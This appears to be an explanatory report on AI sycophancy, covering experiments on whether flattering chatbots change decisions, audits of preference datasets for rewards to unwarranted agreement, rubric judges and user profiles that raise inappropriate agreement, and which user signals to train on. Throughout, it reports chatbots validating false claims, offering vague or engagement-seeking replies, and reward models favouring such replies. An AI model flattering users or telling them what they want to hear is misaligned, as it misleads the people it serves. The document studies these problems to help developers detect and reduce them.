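*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested whether sycophantic advice changes what people choose, and most researchers did not expect the results. Its 1,510 American participants each faced ten of thirty tasks from behavioural economics. Some tasks have correct answers, such as working out a tax bill. Others depend on the person's values, such as deciding how much of $3 to give to a stranger.

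Participants first said which way they were leaning. Then they either decided straight away or talked for about three minutes with a chatbot. One version of the chatbot imitated an ordinary consumer chatbot. The other had the same instructions plus an instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. Everyone did some tasks under each condition.

Both chatbots were sycophantic. Of the considerations that the ordinary one raised, 62% favoured the user's leaning, and for the more sycophantic one the figure was 77%. If such advice simply pushed people further the way they were going, those who leaned in opposite directions should have ended up further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann tested this with the equation

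choice = a + b₀ × (leaning up) + b₁ × (chat and leaning up) + b₂ × (chat and leaning down) + error

where "up" means one of the two directions, such as giving more money. The chat changes the gap between the two sides by b₁ − b₂. For the ordinary chatbot, b₁ was −0.113 and b₂ was +0.103, so both groups moved towards the middle and the gap shrank by 0.216 standard deviations. It went from 1.03 without a chat to 0.81 with one. With the more sycophantic chatbot the gap was about 1.00, statistically indistinguishable from having no chat.

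The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks. The only task with even weak signs of widening was about how much people would pay for two bags of coffee. One such result among 30 tasks could easily be due to chance.

A narrower gap is not always an improvement, since there is no correct amount to give a stranger. The tasks with right answers are more informative. On those, the ordinary chatbot raised accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations over no chat, so its sycophancy did not make the average decision worse than deciding alone. Making the chatbot more sycophantic stopped it from moving people towards the middle, which is a loss where that movement was useful, but it did not make their positions more extreme than they would have been without a chat.

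Conlon and Schwardmann think the ordinary chatbot helped because it passed on information along with the validation. The gap narrowed more in conversations where the chatbot raised more opposing arguments or stated more facts. In tasks with a right answer, it also narrowed more when the chatbot mentioned a number close to that answer. Flattery was a poor predictor by comparison. These are correlations between conversations, so they are weaker evidence than the randomised comparison. But they fit a case in which a chatbot calls the coffee plan bold and still leaves the woman better informed by mentioning that subscribers tend to cancel.

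Users did not prefer the extra sycophancy either. They rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful (by 0.07 points) and slightly less enjoyable (by 0.03 points). They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot again, though this difference could be due to chance. That choice took effect for a few randomly selected participants. By comparison, users were 5.6 percentage points more likely to ask for GPT-5.2 again than for the older GPT-4o.

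This result conflicts less with the other experiments than it seems to, because they made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared support with condemnation, and Ibrahim and colleagues compared an affirming chatbot with one that had the affirmation removed. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary amount of agreement with an unusually large one. People may like a chatbot more as it moves from criticism to ordinary agreement, but be indifferent to further agreement or tire of it. They may also want support over a quarrel with a sister but not over a tax bill.

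The tasks are very different from the conversations in which people spiralled into delusions, and three minutes is a short time. Conlon and Schwardmann reply that experts did expect a problem in these tasks, since 82.3% of 249 surveyed researchers predicted that the ordinary chatbot would widen the gap. But the survey mentioned sycophancy first, which may have encouraged that answer.

Research on political views is mixed too. PsyPost reported on experiments in which sycophantic chatbots inflated people's belief that they were better than average. In the same research, according to Conlon and Schwardmann, standard models did not shift attitudes on four divisive issues, though versions instructed to agree or disagree sometimes did. Ibrahim and colleagues found no better-than-average effect after three weeks (d = 0.06).

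### Answers that feel clear

Most of these experiments varied how much a chatbot agreed with people. The shop owner who read about turning a daily ritual into a relationship had a different problem, because the answer left her confused but she felt that she understood it.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment with a language model. People judged how likely the model's answers to factual questions were to be correct. When they read the model's usual explanations, they overestimated its accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. A developer who collected ratings from these people might well conclude that the longer answers were better.

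Still, this is misplaced confidence in an answer, which differs from confusion about it, since someone can perfectly follow a long explanation that is wrong. Older experiments without chatbots come closer to measuring the feeling of understanding.

Carpenter, Wilford and colleagues (2013), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, showed students one of two short videos of the same instructor explaining a scientific concept. The instructor either stood upright and spoke fluently without notes, or slumped, looked away and spoke haltingly. Students who saw the fluent version expected to remember more and rated the teaching higher, but they did not remember significantly more when tested.

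Technical language can also make a bad explanation more satisfying. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg, Keil and colleagues gave people good and bad explanations of psychological findings, some with added neuroscience that was irrelevant to the logic. Non-experts found the explanations more satisfying when they included neuroscience, especially the bad ones. Neuroscience experts did not share this preference. User ratings of chatbot answers may have the same problem, because most people ask chatbots about things they are not expert in.

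Such results are a reason to be careful with Hall and Hart's finding that people felt they learned more from a challenging chatbot. They may have learned more, and their feeling didn't just reflect liking, since they enjoyed their conversations less. But the students in the lecture experiment were wrong about how much they had learned.

Tests over a longer period can give different results. Mansoor's *Over-reliance on chatbots can diminish critical-thinking skills, study finds* describes a four-week Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that repeatedly quizzed 67 people on whether pairs of headlines and images were real. AI assistants were useful for spotting fakes, but the study raised the concern that relying on them too much weakens people's own ability to do so. A correct and welcome answer can still leave a person less able to manage without it, although 67 people is a small sample.

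There is much less evidence about confusion than about agreement. Hall and Hart, Cheng and colleagues, Ibrahim and colleagues, and Conlon and Schwardmann tested more than 7,400 people between them, mainly to find out what happens when a chatbot takes the user's side, and none of them set out to test confusing answers. Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of a language model's explanations, but they measured confidence in its answers. The rest of the case that people reward confusing chatbot answers is extrapolated from lectures and written explanations. The extrapolation is plausible because a fluent chatbot answer has much in common with a fluent lecture, but none of these experiments gave people a muddled chatbot answer and then asked them to explain it.

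### What people liked and what helped them

| Experiment | What people liked more | What helped them more | How researchers measured the help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall and Hart, as described by Lee | Validating chatbot | Challenging chatbot, by participants' own account | Self-reported learning; length and depth of replies |
| Cheng and colleagues | Supportive advice | Critical advice, if making peace was the right outcome | Stated intentions; apologies in letters |
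| Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks | Sycophantic chatbot | Neutral chatbot, slightly, for social satisfaction; no difference in humility or time with others | Self-report |
| Conlon and Schwardmann, ordinary chatbot or no chat | No comparison possible | Ordinary chatbot | Accuracy on tasks with right answers |
| Conlon and Schwardmann, ordinary or more sycophantic chatbot | Ordinary chatbot, by a very small margin | Ordinary chatbot, if moving towards the middle was useful | Decisions, many without a right answer |
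| Steyvers and colleagues | Longer explanations, judged by confidence in the answer | Neither | Accuracy of the answers |
| Carpenter and colleagues | Fluent lecture | Neither | Memory test |
| Weisberg and colleagues | Explanations with irrelevant neuroscience | Neither; the addition hid flaws in bad explanations | Logic of the explanations, fixed in advance |

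## Auditing preference data for rewards to unwarranted agreement

Those experiments tested chatbots that researchers had instructed to flatter or to argue. A developer about to train on a particular set of preference data needs to know how often its raters picked the reply that agreed more with the user, and whether the user was right in those cases. The developer can also check a finished reward model by having it score replies that differ in how much they agree with the user.

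### The 2023 finding

Much of the case that human ratings reward flattery goes back to 2023. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more concise or closer to the user's beliefs. For each feature it recorded +1 if reply A had more of it, −1 if reply B did, and 0 if they were level. The researchers then fitted a formula to the crowdworkers' choices:

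P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is one of GPT-4's comparisons, each α is the weight the raters seemed to give that feature, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in a separate set of pairs. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, correctly predicted about 72%.

Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors of which reply won, though in some versions of the analysis sounding authoritative was a stronger one. Truthfulness also helped a reply win. Each effect was small, changing a reply's chance of winning by at most about 6 percentage points, such as from 50% to 56%, with everything else equal.

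The formula adds up the features, so it gives agreement the same weight whether the user is right or wrong. Raters who liked agreement only when the user was right could have produced the same result.

In a second test, the researchers collected 266 misconceptions, such as the idea that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and scored replies to them with the reward model used to train Claude 2. A persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the error usually scored higher than the false reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the false reply scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also usually preferred the explained correction, but less often as the misconceptions got harder.

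This was a deliberately hard test. Each false reply was the best of 4,096 drafts, and the crowdworkers could not look anything up. The 95% figure also comes from comparing a polished argument with a correction that gave no explanation, so it may partly reflect a preference for detail.

Best-of-N sampling with that reward model reduced two of three kinds of sycophancy, while reinforcement learning with it increased some kinds. The chatbot was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so Sharma, Tong and colleagues concluded only that human preferences were probably part of the cause.

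### Judging agreement against the claim

A chatbot is often right to agree, as when the woman with the coffee plan remarks that subscribers tend to cancel. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study from October 2026, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues therefore counted only inappropriate agreement, meaning validation of a claim, preference or self-assessment that calls for correction, qualification or resistance.

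Their grader is an AI model that works in two steps. It first gives each claim the user makes one of seven validity labels:

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Accurate and well supported | The Earth orbits the Sun |
| Partially valid | True in part, but missing an important qualification | Cutting all carbs is the healthiest diet |
| Invalid | Evidence refutes it | The Great Wall is visible from space |
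| Unsupported | Could have evidence behind it, but lacks it | Turmeric cures arthritis |
| Contested | Experts disagree, with evidence on both sides | Remote work is more productive |
| Religious or value-based | Evidence is the wrong tool for judging it | A statement of faith |
| Unverifiable | Concerns the user's own experience | My boss yelled at me today |

The grader then rates the reply's agreeability from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). The scores in between cover soft challenges, clarifying questions, neutral replies, omissions and implicit validation. In one example of implicit validation, a user asks how vaccines cause autism, and the reply calls the science "complex and still debated" without mentioning that the evidence is firmly against the idea.

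A fixed rule combines the two steps. Validating an invalid claim counts as inappropriate agreement, and strongly challenging a valid claim counts as a separate error, inappropriate pushback.

Three of the researchers labelled 299 replies by hand, and the grader matched their majority verdict on 275 of them (92%). It also matched expert verdicts on 92 of 99 further examples. In all 24 mismatches in the larger set, the grader flagged a reply that the researchers' majority had passed. It flagged 155 replies where they flagged 131, so its absolute rates are probably too high.

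The 92% may also make the task look easier than it is, because the three researchers discussed their disagreements before settling their labels. When three AI models graded the same preference data, each pair agreed on 71% to 78% of replies, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.39 to 0.52. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) makes the broader objection that research on sycophancy does not evaluate how people perceive the replies. The Meta labels share this weakness, since they came from researchers and experts, not from the users who had made the claims.

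### Three datasets and many ties

Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied the grader to three sets of preference data. HH-RLHF is the dataset from the 2023 study. Chatbot Arena contains votes from visitors to a public website who compare answers, usually from two different models. In Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four replies. Three of the Meta study's authors also helped create Community Alignment, which matters a little because that dataset had the best results.

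The researchers kept 41,783 interactions in which the user had made at least one claim. For each dataset they computed a win-loss margin:

margin = share of pairs where the preferred reply was more agreeable − share where it was less agreeable

| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
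| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable reply 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Raters also favored the more agreeable reply in every dataset when two other AI graders were used, with margins between +7.1 and +10.2 in the first two datasets and no higher than +3.4 in the third.

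These margins include agreement with people who were right. For inappropriate agreement alone, the margin fell to +2.3 points in HH-RLHF, +2.0 in Chatbot Arena and +0.1 in Community Alignment. Random grading errors would tend to shrink these margins, so the true margins may be somewhat larger.

Raters also disliked being wrongly corrected. The preferred reply was less likely than the rejected one to push back on a valid claim, by 2.5 points in HH-RLHF, 4.1 in Chatbot Arena and 0.7 in Community Alignment. In Chatbot Arena, this gap was about twice as large as the gap for inappropriate agreement. Some of the apparent preference for flattery is therefore a reasonable dislike of chatbots that argue with people who are right.

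### Which claims attract the reward

The margins vary a great deal with the kind of claim, as this selection shows (in percentage points):

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
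| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The last row is the most worrying for anyone training on Chatbot Arena votes. When a user made a wrong moral claim, its voters favoured the more validating reply by a wide margin. Such a claim might be a tenant's insistence that a negligent landlord deserves a flood of fake reviews. Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less validating reply in these cases, and favoured it more clearly when people made unsupported claims about themselves (−7.7).

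Margins from small slices are uncertain. The researchers reported any slice with more than 100 comparisons. In a slice of exactly 100 comparisons, half of them ties, a margin near zero would be uncertain by about 14 points in either direction. The −2.3 margin may well reflect no preference at all.

The margin also varied with whether users seemed to want disagreement. In Chatbot Arena, it was +21.8 for valid claims when users signalled that they did not want disagreement and +13.4 when they invited it. For invalid claims from users who invited criticism, it was −3.5. Someone who wants a chatbot to find flaws in a coffee plan may reward a reply that points them out.

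High stakes had no consistent effect on the margin. It was 7.8 points for low-stakes claims and 16.3 for high-stakes claims in Chatbot Arena, but 12.5 and 2.9 in HH-RLHF. The raters' instructions and circumstances probably account for some of the differences between datasets. Chatbot Arena voters pick whichever answer they personally like, while Community Alignment's annotators took part in a project about differing values.

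The margins do not adjust for other differences between the two replies. Chatbot Arena usually compares two different models, so the more agreeable reply may also have been clearer or better informed. The 2023 formula adjusted for such features but could not separate true beliefs from false ones. Neither analysis therefore establishes how much raters reward agreement with an error, apart from a reply's other qualities.

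### What is left of the simple story

Most comparisons in two datasets were ties, and much of the preference for agreement was for agreement with correct claims. One dataset showed almost no preference for agreement. If people generally preferred to hear that they were right, raters should have chosen agreement whether or not users were right. These results weaken the explanation that human feedback teaches chatbots to flatter because people like flattery.

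The evidence supports a narrower claim, that some slices of the data reward unwarranted agreement. Even a small margin can grow in training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that data with many valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model that agreement is good in general. A reward model's training data record which reply won, but not whether the user was right. If the model cannot infer this, it can only learn how much agreement is rewarded on average. The researchers did not train a model on the three datasets, so they could not test how often this happens.

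Other evidence suggests that something after pretraining makes chatbots give in when users object. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 saved versions of open models from five families. Dropping a stated answer after an objection was largely absent from models fresh from pretraining but present in every version with later training. Because that later training includes supervised fine-tuning as well as training on preferences, the result does not show that raters are the cause.

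### AI judges and user profiles

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found two other sources of pressure to agree. One comes from AI judges that score answers against a written rubric. The researchers screened 3,602 values and selected 20, such as empathy and courtesy, that seemed especially likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. Claude Opus then wrote a rubric for each value from instructions that did not mention sycophancy. Its rubric for supportiveness penalised replies that "challenge the user's position". Its rubric for social harmony favoured replies that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". Each value also had a second rubric that rewarded its opposite.

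The researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, separately on each rubric for 1,000 steps. For each prompt, the model wrote eight answers, the judge scored them, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. Models trained to show a value agreed inappropriately on 39.88% of test prompts, against 36.93% for those trained to show its opposite, a gap of 2.95 points. The gap was positive for all 20 values and largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. The overall gap was 1.66 points halfway through training and was still widening when training stopped.

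The 2.95 points are the difference between the results of two opposed rubrics. With a neutral judge the rate was 37.89%, so the well-meaning rubrics raised it by about 2 points. The researchers had also picked values likely to cause trouble. With 20 values drawn at random, some rubrics raised inappropriate agreement and others, such as the one for "realistic expectations", lowered it. The experiment shows that training with a kindly worded rubric can make a model agree too much, but it doesn't show how often real rubrics have this effect.

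The other source is the short user profile that many chatbots receive along with each question, which can increase unwarranted agreement without any training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 prompts, each written in the voice of an invented person and designed to elicit unwarranted agreement. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that person directly before the prompt raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points, from about 22% to 29%. The rate rose for every model, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini.

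Somebody else's profile made little difference, so the effect came from the match with the user. The effect fell to between 2.4 and 3.5 points when a long conversation separated the profile from the question. Real users reveal their preferences less plainly than the invented users did, and the researchers expect the effect to be smaller in ordinary use.

A developer auditing ratings from a chatbot with a memory should record what the chatbot knew about each user. Otherwise, an increase in agreement that came from user profiles could look like a change in what raters want. The 2.95 and 6.97 points describe how often models agreed inappropriately, while the margins for the datasets describe which replies raters chose, so these figures can't be used to rank the three sources.

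### Testing a reward model directly

Sharma and colleagues' 2026 study of Claude.ai compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and also tested a reward model. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations, each ending in a message that invited a disempowering reply, for example by stating a doubtful belief for the chatbot to confirm or asking to be told what to do. The researchers kept the 360 conversations most likely to draw such a reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and Opus 4.5 judged which replies were disempowering.

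The researchers then used best-of-N sampling, which keeps whichever of N drafts a reward model scores highest. If a reward model favours disempowering replies, their share of the selected replies should rise as N increases. For comparison, the researchers added one artificial scorer that always picked a disempowering reply and another that always avoided them. With Anthropic's standard reward model, the share did not change substantially in either direction.

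Raw thumbs ratings had suggested a stronger preference for potentially disempowering conversations, which users rated above average. But those ratings came from different people having different conversations, while the reward model scored replies to the same message. The reward model was also trained to do more than predict what pleases users. The two results are compatible, and they suggest that training directly on raw thumbs ratings would be riskier than training on this reward model's scores. Because the test prompts were artificial, it is somewhat uncertain how the reward model would behave on ordinary ones.

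The test also counted as disempowering some replies that many people would find harmless. In one conversation, an overwhelmed user who has not eaten asks the chatbot to "just decide for me". Both replies advise eating first, then returning to the report that is due. The reward model gave 0.838 to the reply that simply issued instructions and −0.139 to the one that handed the decision back. If those scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the reply with instructions would be preferred 73% of the time. Neither reply misleads the user. Sharma and colleagues found that their grader sometimes rated identical advice differently depending on whether the reply added a phrase like "you know best".

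For a more controlled test, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to add one feature, such as flattery or vagueness, to replies while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. They chose the more flattering version about half the time, and four reward models did so at a similar rate. Three AI judges chose it about 75–85% of the time. A developer who replaces human raters with an AI judge to reduce flattery could therefore end up with more of it.

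In the same test, reward models favoured vague replies far more than people did, and disagreed with the human majority on over half of the pairs used to test vagueness. The shop owner's four empty paragraphs might therefore score well with a reward model even if raters would have preferred a more specific answer shown beside them.

### Working through an audit

To audit preference data, the auditor draws a sample and marks whether each user's claim is correct before looking at which reply won, so that the winner does not influence the label. An AI grader can do most of this labeling, while people who know the subject check a portion by hand. The auditor then marks how much each reply agrees with the user's claim. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a method for turning recorded choices into readable principles, which the auditor can inspect for biases that nobody thought to label.

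Suppose a company labels 1,000 comparisons from its business-advice chatbot and gets these invented figures:

| User's claim | Comparisons | More agreeable reply won | Equal | Less agreeable reply won | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 800 | 280 | 360 | 160 | +15 |
| Needs correction | 200 | 50 | 80 | 70 | −10 |
| All | 1,000 | 330 | 440 | 230 | +10 |

The margin in the first row is (280 − 160) / 800, or +15 points. In the second it is (50 − 70) / 200, or −10, so these raters preferred correction when the user was wrong. The overall margin is still +10 because four fifths of the claims were valid. On its own, that figure looks like a preference for flattery, much like the one in HH-RLHF.

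Before acting on the −10, the auditor should check whether it could be chance:

standard error = √((share won by more agreeable + share won by less agreeable − margin²) / comparisons)

For the second row, the standard error is √((0.25 + 0.35 − 0.01) / 200), or about 5.4 points. The 95% range extends about twice that far on either side of the estimate, from −21 to +1 points, so the company should label more claims of this kind before relying on the result.

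If the figure holds up, the company can rebalance the data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend reweighting slices so that pressure to agree does not build up where users need correction. Counting each comparison in the second row four times gives both kinds of claim equal weight and lowers the overall margin to +2.5, the average of +15 and −10. A reward model that cannot tell good claims from bad would then learn a much weaker general preference for agreement.

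Reweighting helps here only because the raters favoured correction. If the second row had been +23, like the figure for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, counting it four times would have strengthened the reward for unwarranted agreement. The company would then need to leave those comparisons out or ask people who can check the claims to judge the comparisons again.

After rebalancing, the company retrains the reward model and tests it on fresh pairs. These should include valid claims, because a reward model that always favoured contradicting the user would score very well on the invalid ones. The company also needs to check each bias separately, since the average can improve while one bias gets worse. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to repair reward models by adding training pairs in which the biased reply was marked as the loser. Across five biases, the average rate at which the models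 disagreed with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%.

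## Choosing a user signal and deciding how much it should count

A company that wants to train a chatbot on its users' behaviour has to decide which behaviour to use as a signal and how much that signal should count relative to its other rewards. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, hearts, further messages, written complaints and return visits come from different people at different moments, and a chatbot trained on one can behave quite differently from a chatbot trained on another.

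### What each signal records

Few users rate chatbot answers. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, followed 372 Google programmers who used an in-house coding assistant for nine weeks. The programmers gave a thumbs up or down in about 200 of some 36,000 exchanges, or 0.6%. Users of Meta AI, Meta's general chatbot, leave a heart even less often, on about 0.1% of messages, according to Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*.

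Users who leave ratings may not resemble those who don't. In *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, Hong and Potteiger (2026) examined 8,880 customer-support conversations at a consumer-goods company. Customers rated only 6% of them, giving an average of 3.62 out of 5. When GPT-4.1 estimated satisfaction from the transcripts of all the conversations, the average was 2.91. The size of that gap depends on how accurately the model estimates satisfaction among customers who left no rating. Its estimates correlated at about 0.65 with the ratings customers did leave, and the study comes from a company whose own software made the estimates. Still, the gap suggests that it isn't safe to assume only angry people leave ratings.

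Written reactions are much more common than clicks, and most of them are complaints. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The model labelled 17% as criticism of the previous answer, 1% as praise and 82% as neither. The Google programmers' messages were about 7% negative and 1% positive. Unlike a thumbs down, a written complaint can also show what was wrong with the answer, such as a missing label on a chart.

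Users rarely praise a chatbot, and some of their praise rewards answers it shouldn't have given. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When they read examples, they saw users praising the chatbot for going along with improper requests.

Complaints can count against good answers, because users also complain when a chatbot rightly refuses something. Peng and colleagues found and corrected 572 such cases among about 186,000 training examples, or 0.3%. With the corrections, their smaller reward model gave the higher score to a proper refusal in 90.4% of test pairs, up from 28.5% without them. But the corrections also reduced how often it gave the higher score to helpful answers to harmless requests, from 97.0% to 72.0%.

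The same reward model is also good evidence that user feedback can favour accuracy. Peng and colleagues trained it on users' written reactions, without paid annotators. On a benchmark for choosing correct answers, the larger version scored 65.6%, slightly above all eight conventional reward models in the comparison. Its lead was bigger, 69.7% to 62.8%, on a test in which style and length can distract from the facts. Peng and colleagues suggest that users tend to object to long answers that are wrong. This works only where users can spot the error, and they are more likely to notice that a program is broken than that advice about a food licence is wrong.

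Continued conversation is the most plentiful signal, since every reply either gets another message or doesn't. But people also write back when they are annoyed. Among the Google programmers, conversations with negative remarks lasted about ten exchanges, compared with six for positive ones and four for neutral ones.

A chatbot can learn to provoke such replies. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) used 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, an early Meta chatbot, to train classifiers that predicted different user reactions. The chatbot then drafted 20 responses at a time, and a classifier picked one.

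| What the classifier predicted | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies | Human preference over the original chatbot (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original chatbot) | 17.0% | 9.0% | – |
| The user will reply | 24.5% | 12.5% | −1.0 |
| The user's next message will be at least 20 words long | 17.0% | 12.5% | +12.0 |
| The user's next message will be joyful and at least five words long | 8.5% | 6.0% | +9.5 |

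The last column is the share of comparisons that the new replies won minus the share they lost. Selecting for any reply made the chatbot more controversial without making people like it more. Selecting for joy halved the controversial replies. However, a chatbot that avoids upsetting people may also avoid telling them unwelcome facts, and Pang and colleagues did not test this.

Return visits come closest to what a business wants, but they are slow and expensive to measure. A company has to keep the same people on the same version for weeks, and then gets one outcome per person for what may be hundreds of replies. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, did this on Chai, an app for chatting with artificial friends and fictional characters. They compared three reward models with no reward model over 30 days:

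| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for a new version of the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The margins of error on the last column are about 4.5 points. The reward model that lengthened conversations most brought back the fewest extra users, so a company cannot safely use time spent chatting as a measure of loyalty. Loyalty does not measure accuracy either, because a user who likes a misleading answer has good reason to return.

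Chai also asked users to rate some replies from one to four stars, and 84% of those ratings were four stars. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, which could be chance. One that predicted ratings of three stars or more lengthened them by 9.8%. When most ratings are the top mark, the few low ones are more informative.

All these signals come from the person who asked the question. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that this makes sycophancy worse, because someone who holds a misconception will tend to prefer an answer that repeats it. An outside rater might not have the same misconception. The paper does not test this conjecture.

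| Signal | What it records | How common it is | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | A deliberate verdict on a reply | 0.6% of the programmers' exchanges | Raters may differ from everyone else |
| Heart | Warmth, often at a goodbye | About 0.1% of Meta AI's messages | Little information about accuracy |
| Further message | The user kept going | A yes or no for every reply | Annoyed people also write back |
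| Written complaint | A fault the user noticed | 7% of the programmers' exchanges; 17% of WildChat follow-ups | Users also object to proper refusals |
| Return visit | The user came back | One outcome per user per period | Slow, and hard to trace to any reply |

This evidence most strongly supports using complaints, provided that someone checks whether they are justified. It gives the least support to rewarding further messages on their own.

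### How a rare signal favours one kind of conversation

Feedback is rare, and this matters more because some users are likelier to give it than others. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites response rates of 0.5% to 5% for chatbots in use, with users 10 to 30 times as likely to respond in some kinds of conversation as in others.

Suppose a chatbot sends a million messages, a tenth of them in conversations about companionship, and users leave hearts on 0.1% of all messages. That makes 1,000 hearts. If users are ten times as likely to leave a heart in a companionship conversation, the share of hearts from those conversations is

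share of hearts = (0.1 × 10) / (0.1 × 10 + 0.9) = 53%

So 526 hearts come from 100,000 companionship messages and 474 from the other 900,000. If users are thirty times as likely to leave a heart on a companionship message as on any other, the share of hearts from companionship rises from 53% to 77%. Collecting more data doesn't help, because a hundred million messages would produce a hundred times as many hearts in the same proportions.

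Developers often duplicate rare positive examples, or discard negative ones, to give the reward model enough positives to learn from. This doesn't correct the imbalance between companionship and other messages either. If 10% of the messages in the resulting training set have hearts, the ten-to-one figures above imply that about 37% of the companionship messages have them, compared with 5.5% of the others. A reward model could then predict hearts fairly well just by recognising companionship, without evaluating the reply. Nie and colleagues later found that Meta's signal models could take this kind of shortcut.

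When a reward model compares two replies to the same message, a bonus for the topic cancels out because both replies get it. The harm comes from what the model learns about good replies. Most of its examples of success are replies to people seeking company, and it may judge replies to someone asking about tax by the same standard.

The developer can correct for this by counting each companionship heart as a tenth, which brings those conversations back to 10% of the total. But this doesn't correct for differences within a topic. If only the happiest companionship users leave hearts, the reweighted companionship data will still come only from them.

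### Meta's experiment with hearts

Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and related to users' longer-term satisfaction. To check the last point, they tested whether new users' reactions on their first day predicted whether they would be active 8 to 14 days later. They adjusted for how many messages each user sent that day and how often the user generated images.

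| First-day signal, per 10-point increase in its rate | Odds ratio for still being active |
|---|---|
| Hearts | 1.08 |
| Thumbs up | 1.05 |
| Thumbs down | 0.93 |

An odds ratio of 1.08 means that the odds of staying (the chance of staying divided by the chance of leaving) are 8% higher. If 30% of users normally stay, about 31.6% would stay with the higher odds. For someone who received ten replies on the first day, a 10-point increase would be about one extra heart.

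The researchers chose hearts because they had the strongest positive link. The thumbs down had a negative link almost as strong, since 1/0.93 is about 1.08. Neither figure shows that earning a heart makes anyone stay, because people who already like an app are probably more likely both to leave hearts and to return.

Next, they trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get a heart. They trained it on a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts, and included up to ten turns of each conversation. On later conversations, the model scored a reply with a heart higher than a reply without one about 85% of the time.

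It was even better at predicting how many hearts whole versions of the chatbot would earn. The researchers took ten earlier versions, none of them trained to earn hearts, and scored each version's answers to the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a 0.95 correlation with the changes in hearts that Meta had measured when it tested those versions on live users. A company could therefore estimate how many hearts a new version would earn without releasing it.

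That is impressive, but the reward model only predicts hearts. The researchers found that it seemed poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and thought it would probably be useful only for improving tone and style. This is a little surprising, because some of the hearts in the training data were on factual answers that seemed correct. Evidently the model could recognise warmth much more easily than factual accuracy.

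It also tended to give lower scores to valid refusals, which users rarely reward with a heart. Filtering the training data with a simple safety classifier barely helped, whereas the 572 corrections in *WildReward* had a large effect. Han and colleagues left the data mostly unfiltered and relied on a separate safety reward to protect refusals.

They then trained three versions of a chatbot based on Llama 3, Meta's open model. The training rewards for all three had weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, but the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta randomly assigned users to one of the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

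| Measure | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
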